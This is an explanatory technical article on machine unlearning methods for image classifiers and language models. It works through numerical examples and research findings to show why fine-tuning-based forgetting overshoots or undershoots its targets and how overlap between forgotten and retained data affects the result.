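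The privacy test used a simple attacker trained to tell forgotten images from unseen ones by their loss. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. On one of the networks, with 100 images to forget, SCRUB made those images easier to identify, raising the attacker's accuracy from 65% before unlearning to 78%. Rewinding lowered it to 59%, near the retrained model's 54%. In the other three combinations of network and forget set, the attacker's accuracy against SCRUB was already between 52% and 54%, and rewinding did not change it.

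SCRUB with rewinding also did best against a stronger attack that models each example separately. To save computation, the researchers didn't actually rewind in that test, but instead discarded SCRUB runs whose forget error differed from the held-out error by more than 0.1.

These are good results for a method that ran five to eight times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10, although it was only two to three times as fast on the faces. SCRUB with rewinding matched retraining less closely when the forget set was very small. When the forget set was ten images, a larger network treated with this method misclassified 40% of them on average, against 19% for the retrained model. With 20 images, the figures were 23% and 19.5%. Kurmanji and colleagues switched off data augmentation, the usual practice of varying the training images, so their original networks had memorised more than a modern classifier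 would.

### Random labels and an incompetent teacher

Random relabelling uses ordinary training instead of ascent. The developer gives each example to be forgotten a random label and continues training the model on it, often alongside the retain set. Cadet and colleagues' version draws new labels at every pass.

This loss does have a lowest point. If the labels come equally often from ten classes, the average loss on an example is lowest when the model gives every class a probability of 10%. The true class then has a loss of 2.3, whereas the target loss in the earlier photo example was only 0.105. Random relabelling can therefore converge, but for most examples it converges to the wrong predictions. If the random label is never the true one, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the true class a probability of zero.

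Accuracy can hide this damage. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used random relabelling to make a model forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The model misclassified 7.6% of the forgotten images, not far from the retrained model's 5.2%. But a membership inference test classified 37% of them as images the model had never trained on, compared with 13% for the retrained model. Many predictions were still correct but much less confident than they should have been. Adding ordinary training on the retain set does not necessarily repair all the damage. According to an analysis in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), it can restore the model's answers on the retained examples without restoring them on other inputs close to the forgotten ones.

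Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, replace the random labels with the predictions of an incompetent teacher, usually a network with random, untrained weights. The original model acts as a competent teacher, and the student again starts as a copy of it. The loss on one example is

- for a retained example, the KL divergence from the original model's probabilities to the student's
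- for a forgotten example, the KL divergence from the untrained network's probabilities to the student's

The student trains on the whole forget set mixed with a sample of the retain set. Chundawat and colleagues used 30% of the retain set and a single pass, with a learning rate of 0.0001 in their main tests. Replacing the teacher network with a program that gives all classes equal probabilities plus a little noise worked about as well.

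In one test, Chundawat and colleagues merged the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 photo collection into 20 broad ones and made the model forget all pictures of babies, which belonged to the class "people". The retrained model still recognised 82% of the babies as people, and the unlearned one 77%. A student that fully copied an untrained teacher would get about 5% right, so matching the retrained model this closely depends on stopping training long before the loss on the forget set reaches its lowest point. A membership test gave the babies an average probability of 0.84 of being training data under the retrained model and 0.58 under the unlearned one. The unlearned model's figure is too low when retraining is the standard, although Chundawat and colleagues treat a lower number as better.

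The incompetent-teacher method matched retraining much more closely than random relabelling did on brain recordings from seizure patients. After unlearning 50 recordings, the incompetent-teacher model classified 74% of them correctly and the relabelled model 30%, compared with 70% for a model retrained without them. Kurmanji and colleagues got worse results with their own implementation. It was the fastest method they tried, but using it to unlearn 100 CIFAR-10 images raised one network's error on the retain set from zero to 14.5%.

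### Sparsity and SalUn

The two-weight model suggests another remedy for retain-set fine-tuning. Its second weight stays at 3 because nothing pulls it down. Sparsity-penalised fine-tuning adds such a pull. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes it as training on the retained data with an ℓ1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute sizes of all weights:

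loss = (average loss on the retain set) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same small amount at each step. If a weight helps fit the retained data, the loss on those data pushes it back away from zero. With a squared-error loss, a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the second weight in the example reaches zero after 3,000 steps and the first settles at 1.95, which is nearly the retrained model's (2, 0). Real networks seldom use such separate weights for the retained and forgotten data, and the penalty also shrinks weights that help fit the retained data. The settings are λ, the learning rate and the number of passes.

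Jia and colleagues also tried pruning the network before unlearning, by setting the smallest weights to zero and keeping them there. Fine-tuning produced much more forgetting after they removed over 90% of the weights, but accuracy began to fall when they removed 99%. They report a 77% gain in forgetting for the penalised version over plain fine-tuning.

SalUn chooses weights by their effect on the forget set. It works in three steps:

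1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set, using the original weights.
2. Select the weights whose slopes are at or above the median in size, which is about half of them, and freeze the rest.
3. Train the selected weights on

SalUn loss = (average loss on the forget set with random wrong labels) + α × (average loss on the retain set)

The developer sets α, the threshold for selecting weights, the learning rate and the number of passes. Freezing half the weights limits the damage, but training on the labels still moves the model towards the same wrong result.

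Fan and colleagues compared the methods by their average distance from the retrained model on four measures: errors on the forget set, the membership test, and accuracy on the retain set and the test set. When forgetting a tenth of CIFAR-10, the distance was 1.2 percentage points for SalUn, 2.3 for sparsity-penalised fine-tuning, 3.8 for plain fine-tuning and 7.2 for random relabelling. SalUn took under three minutes, against 43 for retraining. This average favours methods that barely change the model, because an unchanged model already does well on two of the four measures. Plain fine-tuning had a smaller average distance than random relabelling even though it misclassified only 0.6% of the forget set, against 5.2% for the retrained model.

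SalUn can also select weights that the retained examples rely on. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) found that SalUn forgot one kind of fish well but lowered accuracy on other fish, while fine-tuning and sparsity-based methods preserved accuracy on the other fish but forgot little. Ding and colleagues propose using the retain set to choose the weights instead, to preserve features that both sets share.

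### Methods for language models

Developers use the same combinations on text. Gradient difference is NegGrad+ with equal weights on the two averages:

gradient difference loss = (average loss on retained text) − (average loss on forgotten text)

Each step uses a minibatch of both the text to forget and the retained text, and many versions add a weight to one of the loss terms. A large language model's real retain set is nearly all of its training text, which is far too much to train on again. Developers therefore use a small sample of it, or general text such as Wikipedia articles, and knowledge missing from the text they use is less protected.

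The KL penalty replaces the ordinary loss on retained text, while the ascent on forgotten text stays the same. At each position in the retained text, it measures the KL divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities to the current model's. Unlike the ordinary loss, the penalty covers the whole vocabulary, so it also protects the probabilities of the second and third most likely tokens. But the original model learned from the forget set too, so in principle the penalty preserves any influence that set had on its predictions for retained text. SCRUB and the incompetent-teacher method share this flaw.

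Either term can accompany NPO in place of plain ascent.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes what happens inside the model. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on to the next. Before training, the developer picks one layer and draws a random direction u, which stays fixed. The loss is

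RMU loss = (average squared distance between the activations on forgotten text and c × u) + α × (average squared distance between the current and original activations on retained text)

where c sets how large the scrambled activations should be. Training changes the weights of only a few layers, up to and including the chosen one. On text about the unwanted subject, the later layers then receive a signal that has little to do with what the text said, and the model answers poorly. On other text, they receive roughly what they did before.

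Unlike the ascent loss, the forget term has a minimum, which is zero and is reached when the activations equal c × u. But this target is arbitrary, and a retrained model would process the forgotten text with ordinary activations, as it does any unfamiliar text. Matching a retrained model isn't RMU's main aim, though, because RMU is meant to remove a body of knowledge.

### The methods compared

The hyperparameter counts below include the learning rate and the length of the run. They include batch sizes only for SCRUB, which uses them to balance its two kinds of step.

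| Method | Effect on forget examples | Effect on retain examples | What stops it | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-set fine-tuning | None directly | Ordinary training | Chosen number of passes | 2 |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss | Ordinary training | Chosen number of passes; the loss has no lower limit | 3 |
| SCRUB | Pushes predictions away from the original model's | Pulls predictions towards the original model's, plus ordinary training | Chosen number of passes; rewinding can select an earlier one | 8 |
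| Random relabelling | Trains on random labels | None, or ordinary training | Chosen number of passes; lowest loss is near-random guessing | 2 or 3 |
| Incompetent teacher | Pulls predictions towards an untrained network's | Pulls predictions towards the original model's | Usually one pass; lowest loss is near-random guessing | 4, including the choice of teacher |
| Sparsity-penalised fine-tuning | None directly; unneeded weights shrink | Ordinary training with a penalty on weights | Chosen number of passes | 3 |
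| SalUn | Trains about half the weights on random wrong labels | Ordinary training of the same weights | Chosen number of passes | 4 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss | Ordinary training | Chosen number of steps; the loss has no lower limit | 2 or 3 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | Raises the loss | Pulls predictions towards the original model's | Chosen number of steps; the loss has no lower limit | 3 |
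| RMU | Moves activations towards a fixed random direction | Holds activations near their original values | Chosen number of steps; the forget term is lowest at c × u | 5 |

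## Why the methods do not know when to stop

Most of these methods stop after a number of passes or steps that the developer chose in advance. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, traced many failures to the timing of that stop, and Georgiev and colleagues named the difficulty the "missing targets" problem. The argument goes like this:

1. Every forgotten example has its own target loss, the loss that the retrained model would have on it.
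2. The developer doesn't know these targets.
3. During unlearning, different examples reach their targets at different times.
4. So wherever the run stops, some examples have overshot and others have undershot.

### Each example has its own target

Retraining involves chance, so the target loss on a deleted example is an average over all the models that retraining might produce. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) calls this average the deletion floor and proves that the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning keeps the average loss after unlearning close to it. Suppose the loss can't exceed 1 and the target is 0.1. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the average loss after unlearning must be between 0.090 and 0.111. A method that raises it to 0.5 fails the definition unless ε is at least 1.6.

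Targets can differ widely within one dataset. Polat and colleagues generated artificial data in which some examples belonged to families of close relatives. They deleted an example, retrained, and divided the squared error on that example by the original model's ordinary test error. The median ratio was 0.326 when the example had no relatives, 0.041 when one relative remained in the training data, and 0.020 when fifteen did. Their models predicted numbers instead of classes, but classifiers probably show a similar effect.

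For some examples, the target is hardly higher than the current loss. In a blog post, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a sentence from Harry Potter: "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more." A model that was never trained on the book might predict these words almost as well, because it was trained on plenty of similar prose. Retraining may also raise the loss on retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones, while descent-ascent methods are designed to keep it low.

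### Why the targets are unknown

The direct way to measure a target is to retrain the model, which the developer wants to avoid. The loss on the retain set doesn't show when to stop, because a large network may already have minimised it before unlearning begins, as *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) points out. The retrained model can therefore have the same retain loss as a model that has forgotten nothing.

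### Why examples reach their targets at different times

The photo in the earlier example started at a probability of 0.99 and took about 90 ascent steps to reach its target of 0.90. Suppose a second photo has the same target but starts at 0.999. Its slope starts at 0.001 instead of 0.01, so under the same assumptions it needs about 1,000 steps. After 90 steps, the second photo has only fallen to 0.9989, and after 1,000 steps, the first has a loss of about 900. A third photo that is already at its target should not have had any steps.

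In a real network the examples share weights and don't move this independently, so only an experiment can show how far apart their timings are. Hayes and colleagues ran one on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 examples of their own: 100 random strings, 100 that revealed personal details, and 100 with false answers. They then unlearned one of these groups for ten passes. After each pass, they used a membership inference test to try to distinguish the unlearned texts from texts the model had never seen.

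Unlearning by fine-tuning on the retained data made the random strings hardest to identify after two passes. They became easier to identify from the third pass on, and by the tenth the test identified them as well as it had before unlearning. The test's accuracy on the personal details changed slowly and was still nearly 80% after ten passes. Two passes were therefore about right for the strings but far too few for the personal details. Each kind of text was unlearned in its own run, so these results don't show how examples within one forget set differ.

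### Single images under SCRUB

Georgiev and colleagues looked at single examples within one run, using SCRUB to unlearn a set of CIFAR-10 images. For each image in a random selection, they recorded the margin under many retrained models and fitted a bell curve to those margins. After each pass of SCRUB, they calculated how likely the unlearned models' average margin was under that curve. A high likelihood means the unlearned models treat the image much as retrained models do.

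As SCRUB continued, the model's behaviour on many of the forgotten images got close to that of the retrained models and then moved away from it, at different passes for different images. Final scores more than 10% worse than an image's best were a bigger problem in the forget set than among retained and unseen images.

Georgiev and colleagues attribute the red lines to overshooting. The likelihood alone can't confirm this, because it falls whether a margin is too low or too high. In their runs, SCRUB used the forget set only during the first three or five of up to ten passes. Later training on the retain set may have raised some margins back above the target, which would be undershooting. Either way, the best pass to stop at differed between images.

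SCRUB was also sensitive to its learning rate. When the researchers used it to unlearn 100 similar CIFAR-10 images, the learning rates that met their own cut-off for reasonable results on forgotten, retained and unseen images alike spanned less than a factor of ten.

The result of unlearning also depends on chance. Hayes and colleagues repeated SCRUB on one CIFAR-10 image 100 times, changing only the order of the minibatches. Their membership test usually classified the image as training data with high confidence, but in ten of the runs it classified the image as never used in training. A developer who checks only one run may therefore see a success that the next run wouldn't repeat.

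### Stopping early and rewinding

One approach is to stop when the error on the forget set reaches a fixed level. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) does this for speech recognition, stopping once the model gets 75% of the words in the forget set wrong. The error barely changed during the first passes and then jumped, often within a single pass, so any threshold between 60% and 80% selected much the same model. Such a jump would make a lower target hard to hit. If the retrained model got 20% of the words wrong, a developer who saved the model once per pass might have no saved version close to that.

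A stopping rule built for one method may not work for another. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method that decides when to stop by tracking a progress statistic on part of the forget set. The statistic fell steadily under that method but stayed close to its starting value under gradient difference and SimNPO, so the same rule would not have stopped those methods.

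SCRUB addresses this problem by rewinding, which uses the error on held-out examples to choose among the saved models. Kurmanji and colleagues found that rewinding helped most when the forget set was small. If a developer removes 100 pictures of a class and thousands remain, the retrained model still recognises most of the 100, so SCRUB's very high error on them is too high. A very high error is correct when the developer removes the whole class, because the retrained model then gets all of it wrong.

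Rewinding did well against Kurmanji and colleagues' simple membership test, but a stricter test gives a less favourable result. Hayes and colleagues used SCRUB to forget 200 images of one class and kept only the runs in which accuracy on the forget set was similar to accuracy on held-out images of that class. A membership test with one rule for all images was right less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A test with a separate rule for each image beat guessing by a margin two to three times as large, so many of the images were still identifiable even though average accuracy on the forget set was right.

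### When held-out data can stand in for the target

When the forget set is a random sample of the same population as the held-out examples, the average held-out loss is a good estimate of the average loss that unlearning should reach on the forget set. The retrained model was trained on neither group, so its expected average loss is the same on both. The developer has to measure held-out loss with the original or the unlearned model instead, but if the forget set is 100 random images out of 50,000, the original model should give nearly the same held-out loss as the retrained one.

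Matching the average target loss does not ensure that each photo reaches its own target. Suppose the target loss is 0.02 for half the forgotten photos and 0.50 for the other half. A model with a loss of 0.26 on every photo matches the average exactly, but it has overshot on the first half and undershot on the second.

Held-out data is also a poor guide when the forget set isn't a random sample. Someone who asks for deletion withdraws their own data, and one person's photos tend to look alike. Georgiev and colleagues built forget sets of this kind, such as dogs all facing the same way. A model retrained without those pictures may have a higher error on that pose than on other pictures of dogs, so the error on held-out dogs in general would be too low a target.

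Choosing held-out dogs in the same pose makes the comparison fairer, but the original model does well on them partly because it was trained on the forget set. The effect is most extreme when the forget set is a whole class, since the original model recognises held-out members of the class and the retrained model was not trained on that class at all. This is why Kurmanji and colleagues measure the held-out error at the end of SCRUB, when they expect forgetting to be most complete. The measured error is right only if SCRUB has by then removed what the model learned from the forget set and nothing else.

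### Stopping each example separately

If no single stopping time suits every example, a developer could try to stop unlearning each example when it reaches its own target. Hayes and colleagues tried this with the 100 random strings. They set each string's target to its average log-probability under models trained without the strings. At each step of gradient ascent, they used only the strings whose log-probability was still above target, and they ended the run once more than half of the strings had dropped out.

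It worked better than ordinary ascent but was still far from successful. The membership test was right more than 75% of the time, and many strings kept becoming less likely after they had dropped out. Hayes and colleagues think the model was learning to give any random string a high loss, so steps meant for the remaining strings also affected those that had already reached their targets.

So even known targets aren't enough if they are used only to switch off the ascent, because nothing then keeps an example at its target while ascent continues on the others. Random strings may be an unusually hard case, since they have so much in common with each other and so little with other text. Hayes and colleagues write that fine-tuning schemes "can work, but require extreme precision in their application".

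### Oracle matching

Georgiev and colleagues tested the diagnosis by giving fine-tuning the targets it normally lacks. Their algorithm, oracle matching, takes its name from their word for the retrained model:

1. Train a model on the retain set alone, and record its logits for the images that the fine-tuning will use.
2. Go back to the original model.
3. Combine the whole forget set with a random sample of the retain set.
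4. Go through these images in minibatches, changing the original model's weights by gradient descent to lower the loss below.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a chosen number of passes.

oracle matching loss = average of (current logits − retrained model's logits)²

where the square is summed over the classes. There is no ascent. The loss on a forgotten image rises only if the retrained model's logits imply a higher loss.

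The slope of this loss is zero at the target and changes sign beyond it. If an image's logit overshoots, or steps on other images push it off target, the next step on that image moves it back toward the target. In the two-photo example, the correct class's logit starts at 4.6 for one photo and 6.9 for the other, and the target for both is 2.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap. After 20 steps, the correct class has a probability of about 0.90 for both photos, and further steps bring the logits closer to the target. Ascent needed about 90 steps for one photo and 1,000 for the other.

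The researchers tested oracle matching on two image tasks, CIFAR-10 and Living-17. Living-17 is a subset of ImageNet with 17 broad classes of living things. They used nine forget sets for CIFAR-10 and three for Living-17, some random and others made up of similar images. For each method, they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones using KLoM, which measures how far apart the two groups' margins are on each image.

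Oracle matching came close to the retrained models on forgotten, retained and unseen images, and did far better than gradient ascent, retain-set fine-tuning or SCRUB. Its fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while a model trained from scratch on the retain set needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. The comparison favored the older methods, because the researchers tuned those methods' settings separately for each forget set but kept most of the settings for oracle matching fixed after an initial search.

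It was also much less sensitive to timing. Individual images still approached their targets at different speeds, as they had with SCRUB, but they rarely got worse again, so a developer could run it long enough for the slow ones to get close. It worked over a much wider range of learning rates than SCRUB, and a sample of about 4% of the training data was enough to keep most retained images close to their targets.

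This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reach the goal when the target is known. Some set of weights near the original ones gives almost the same predictions as retraining, and a short run can find it. Oracle matching isn't a usable unlearning method, since step 1 is the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid, and the 5% figure leaves out the compute for it. Georgiev and colleagues went on to replace the recorded logits with predicted ones. Oracle matching also left predictions on some retained images noticeably off, perhaps because the extra training undid some of the original overfitting. Both tasks had few classes, and the researchers expect the method to need a lot of compute when there are many more.

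### A simpler test with linear models

Unlike SCRUB, oracle matching has a target for each forgotten image, and it uses the retrained model's full set of logits on both forgotten and retained images. Georgiev and colleagues separated some of these differences in a linear model with 400 weights, trained on 100 artificial examples, five of which they then removed. A penalty on large weights ensured that there was exactly one retrained solution, so they could measure the distance to it after every step.

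Descent-ascent moved quickly towards the retrained solution at first, then moved away and never came back. Matching the retrained model's outputs on the retained examples alone made almost no progress. Matching them on all 100 examples converged, and did so much faster than ordinary training on the retain set. When the researchers made the penalty 100 times stronger, ordinary training became slightly faster than matching, because the stronger penalty removed what the forgotten examples had left behind.

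For matching on all the examples, they prove that

gap after t steps = (I − 2ηXᵀX)ᵗ × gap at the start

Here the gap is the difference between the current and the retrained weights, X is the table of all training inputs, η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix. If η is small enough, every step shrinks the gap in each direction that the training inputs cover. X has to include the forgotten inputs because less than 0.01% of the necessary change lay in directions covered by the retained inputs. Fine-tuning therefore had to use the forgotten examples with the right outputs for them.

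In this model, a developer could have made descent-ascent work by stopping when the slope of the penalised retain loss was smallest, because that slope is zero only at the retrained solution. Georgiev and colleagues see no obvious way to do this in a deep network.

### Matching outputs without matching weights

Even if an unlearned model's outputs perfectly match those of a model that never learned the material, its weights may still contain it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English half alone. They fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical. To test relearning, they then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model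 learned it much faster.

A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the head start must have come from the bilingual model's original weights. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to make a model forget multiplication and division.

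## When forgotten and retained data overlap

Oracle matching had the right outputs for both retained and forgotten images. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) offers another explanation for why ascent, which lacks those outputs, fails. The two sets resemble each other and depend on the same weights, so a method that changes the model's outputs on one set also changes them on the other.

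A single small ascent step on a forgotten example changes the loss on a retained example by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two examples' loss gradients. The dot product is found by multiplying the gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. If the two examples rely on different weights, it is near zero and the retained loss hardly changes. If they are alike, it is positive and both losses rise. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) points out that when the gradients align, training on retained data also lowers the loss on the data to be forgotten.

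In some networks, the forgotten and retained data overlap almost completely. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports correlations of 0.990 to 0.999 between the gradients of the two sets. The correlations fell to about 0.43 to 0.52 after grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen data long after a network has fitted its training data. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compared forget sets with low, medium and high overlap, measured by how close the two sets were in the network's internal representation. Every method it tested did worse as the overlap grew.

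### Random forget sets

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues first consider a forget set drawn at random from the training data. For the retrained model these are just like test examples, so its chance of getting each one right is its test accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent outcomes, then gives

Pr[forget accuracy and test accuracy differ by t or more] ≤ 2 × exp(−2 × n × t²)

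where n is the number of forgotten examples. For 1,000 examples and a difference of 5 percentage points, the exponent is −2 × 1,000 × 0.0025 = −5, and the bound is 2 × exp(−5), or about 1.3%. For 100 examples the bound comes to 1.21, which is no information at all, since no probability exceeds 1. At 5 points, it becomes informative only from 139 examples upwards.

The bound is also loose. If the test accuracy is 90%, accuracy on 1,000 random examples has a standard deviation of just under one percentage point, so the probability of a five-point gap is far below 1.3%.

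A retrained model with 90% test accuracy will therefore almost certainly get between 85% and 95% of 1,000 forgotten examples right. A method that lowers accuracy on them to 50% has moved the network away from the retrained model. The lemma is compatible with some gradient ascent, because a network that has memorised its training data starts at 100% accuracy on these examples and must fall by about ten points.

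Mavrothalassitis and colleagues go further and say that degrading performance on a random forget set inevitably harms test performance. The lemma doesn't prove this, because it describes only the retrained model. When SCRUB greatly overshot on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network's test error barely rose. Those images may not have been a random sample, but the result suggests that a large network can learn wrong answers to particular images without getting many others wrong.

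### One shared feature

The paper solves a small case exactly for forget sets that aren't random. A linear classifier has one weight for each feature, and each example has a single feature. All the examples with a given feature support the correct answer with equal strength, so the margin on each is that feature's weight, w, and the loss is e^(−w). This exponential loss replaces the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−w)), because it is easier to solve. Training also adds a ridge penalty, (λ/2) × w², which discourages large weights.

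Suppose there are 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, and λ is 0.1. One feature occurs in 200 of the retained examples and 10 of the forgotten ones. For its weight, original training, retraining and descent-ascent all minimise a loss of the same form:

s × e^(−w) + (λ/2) × w²

The three methods differ only in s. Original training averages over all 1,000 examples, so s is 210/1,000 = 0.210. Retraining averages over the retain set, so s is 200/900 = 0.222. Descent-ascent subtracts the forget-set average from the retain-set average, so s is 200/900 − 10/100 = 0.122.

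At the minimum the slope is zero, so λw = s × e^(−w), which rearranges to

w × e^w = s/λ

The number w that solves this equation is W(s/λ), where W is the Lambert function.

| | s/λ | Weight | Loss on a forgotten example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.10 | 0.875 | 0.417 |
| Retrained model | 2.22 | 0.902 | 0.406 |
| Descent-ascent | 1.22 | 0.643 | 0.526 |

Multiplying each weight by its exponential confirms the solutions. For descent-ascent, 0.643 × 1.902 is 1.22.

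Retraining raises the weight because the feature is rarer in the forget set (10%) than in the retain set (22%), so deleting the forget set makes the feature more common in the remaining data. The retrained model therefore has a slightly lower loss on the forgotten examples than the original model, although it was not trained on them. In descent-ascent, those ten examples push the weight down.

With small steps, the weight falls steadily from 0.875 to 0.643, moving away from the retrained weight of 0.902. The distance between them grows from 0.027 for the original model to 0.259 at the end of the descent-ascent run. Stopping early limits this increase but never brings the weight closer to the retrained value than it was originally.

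The lemma behind this example says that descent-ascent and retraining end on opposite sides of the original weight if

|F|² / (|R| × (|F| + |S|)) ≤ f/r ≤ |F|/|R|

Here f and r are the numbers of forgotten and retained examples with the feature, and |F|, |R| and |S| are the sizes of the forget set, the retain set and the full training set. With the totals above, the condition holds when f/r is between 0.0101 and 0.111. In the example, f/r is 10/200 = 0.05, which is within this range. If 200 retained examples have the feature, the condition holds when 3 to 22 forgotten examples have it.

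Outside this range, descent-ascent moves the weight in the same direction as retraining. With one or two forgotten examples, it ends between the original and the retrained weight. With 25, retraining lowers the weight slightly, from 0.908 to 0.902, but descent-ascent lowers it to −0.425, where the classifier gets every example with this feature wrong. With 26 or more, the descent-ascent loss has no minimum, and the weight can fall without limit.

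At the upper end of the range, where the feature is equally common in both sets, retraining leaves the weight unchanged, but descent-ascent drives it to zero because the two averages cancel and only the penalty remains. If the forget set is chosen at random, every common feature is close to this case.

The paper also covers features that overlap only partly. The retained examples have the values (1, c) on two features and the forgotten ones have (c, 1), so c controls how alike they are. There is no complete closed form, but bounds and numerical plots show that descent-ascent still moves the model in the wrong direction for a range of forget-set sizes. With c = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, solving the paper's equations numerically gives an output on the forgotten examples of 0.805 for the original model, 0.809 after retraining and about 0.03 after descent-ascent.

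### A minimum that fine-tuning cannot leave

In the linear model, ordinary training on the retain set would repair the damage, because the retain loss has a single minimum. Many developers finish with such a repair phase, but the paper's last example shows how it can fail when the loss has more than one minimum.

The data sit at four positions on a line, with several identical points at each:

| Position | Label | Points originally | Points after deletion | Net weight in descent-ascent |
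|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | positive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | positive | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A small network with two weights takes each position and its square as inputs. It can't classify all four positions correctly. One solution misclassifies only the single point at 3, and the other only the points at 4.

The original model gets the point at 3 wrong and the other 13 right. We then want to forget two of the four points at 4. Retraining keeps the same solution, which gets 11 of the 12 retained points right. Under descent-ascent, the two forgotten points exactly cancel the two retained points at 4, because they have the same position and label. The other solution gets all 10 points that still count right, but it gets only 10 of the 12 retained points right.

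That solution is also a local minimum of the retain loss. Gradient descent on the retain set starts at this wrong minimum and stays there, because any small step would increase the loss.

This account relies on the paper's own error count and loss plots. The count assumes that every misclassified point adds the same amount to the loss, but the paper's formula compares outputs between 0 and 1 with labels of −1 and 1, so errors on negative points add more. Large steps or the randomness of minibatches might also carry a real network out of such a valley.

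Giving the ascent less weight would prevent the exact cancellation. A similar counterexample exists for any weight, but with a low weight it needs many more forgotten points than the retained points they cancel. If each forgotten point counts a twentieth as much as a retained one, it takes 40 forgotten points at position 4 to cancel the two retained points.

### How much depends on the simplifications

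Replacing the exponential loss with the true logistic loss changes the three weights in the worked example to 0.698, 0.725 and 0.470, but their order stays the same because it depends only on s. Descent-ascent can diverge with the exponential loss but not with the logistic loss. The logistic loss grows only linearly as the weight falls, so the ridge penalty eventually stops the weight from falling further. With 30 forgotten examples, the exponential version has no minimum, while the logistic version has one near −0.48.

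The treatment of the penalty matters more. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues keep λ at 0.1 when retraining, although the average now covers fewer examples. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) instead divides the retained loss by the original number of examples, which is equivalent to raising λ to 0.111. The retrained weight in the example would then be W(2.0) = 0.853, just below the original 0.875, so descent-ascent would start in the right direction and then overshoot. Keeping λ fixed is probably closer to practice, because developers who retrain usually reuse their old settings, but a result that reverses with such a small change is fragile.

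The result also depends on the weight given to ascent. The worked example gives both averages equal weight, as gradient difference does, whereas NegGrad+ usually gives the ascent far less. Multiplying the forget term by 0.05 moves the solution to 0.891, between the original and the retrained weight. Any multiplier below about 0.12 keeps the solution on the retrained model's side of the original weight, but only a multiplier of zero reaches the retrained weight of 0.902. Zhao and colleagues derive the corresponding gap for general linear regression. It disappears when the ascent weight is zero, or in special cases such as a retrained model that already predicts the forgotten examples perfectly. With the ascent weight at zero, the method is ordinary training on the retain set, which reaches the retrained model by itself in these convex problems, so ascent is unnecessary in them and, in the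 worked example, harmful.

*Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026) replies directly to the paper. When training has reached its exact optimum, the gradients of the retain and forget losses, weighted by the sizes of the two sets, cancel, because otherwise another step would still lower the training loss. At the start of unlearning, a gradient step that raises the forget loss therefore points in the same direction as one that lowers the retain loss.

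The worked example is an exception to this rule because descent-ascent there reverses the sign of the forgotten examples' loss but not of their share of the penalty. If it reversed both, the first steps would raise the weight towards 0.902, and later steps would push it past that value. The paper's version is the realistic one because ordinary weight decay keeps shrinking the weights during ascent.

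Van Waerebeke and colleagues' method computes forget gradients only at the original weights and combines them with retain gradients so that the average step is zero at the retrained solution. They proved their results for strongly convex losses and tested the method on logistic regression. In these settings, forget gradients can be useful even when the forget and retain sets overlap.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that using nearly orthogonal data is a simplification. They argue that simple models may be nested inside complex ones, but they have no proof for multi-layer networks and do not establish which correlations are most harmful.

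Real forget sets are seldom random samples, so the random-set lemma rarely applies, and the direction of the change depends on what the forget and retain sets share. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, analyse a small network in which a shortcut feature predicts the label in both sets. A second, more complex feature predicts the correct label in the retain set and the wrong one in the forget set. On the full data the second feature's contributions cancel, so the network learns only the shortcut. A network retrained on the retain set alone relies on the second feature instead, however small the forget set was.

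Here ascent eventually reaches the balance between the two features that retraining produces, so overlap doesn't always send it in the wrong direction. But ascent can take nearly as long as retraining if the initial weights are small enough or the shortcut is strong enough. Random relabelling never reaches that balance, even with added training on the retain set. When the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the second feature.

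### Overlap and the missing target

The missing-targets diagnosis concerns what the developer knows, whereas overlap is a property of the data and the model. Neither implies the other.

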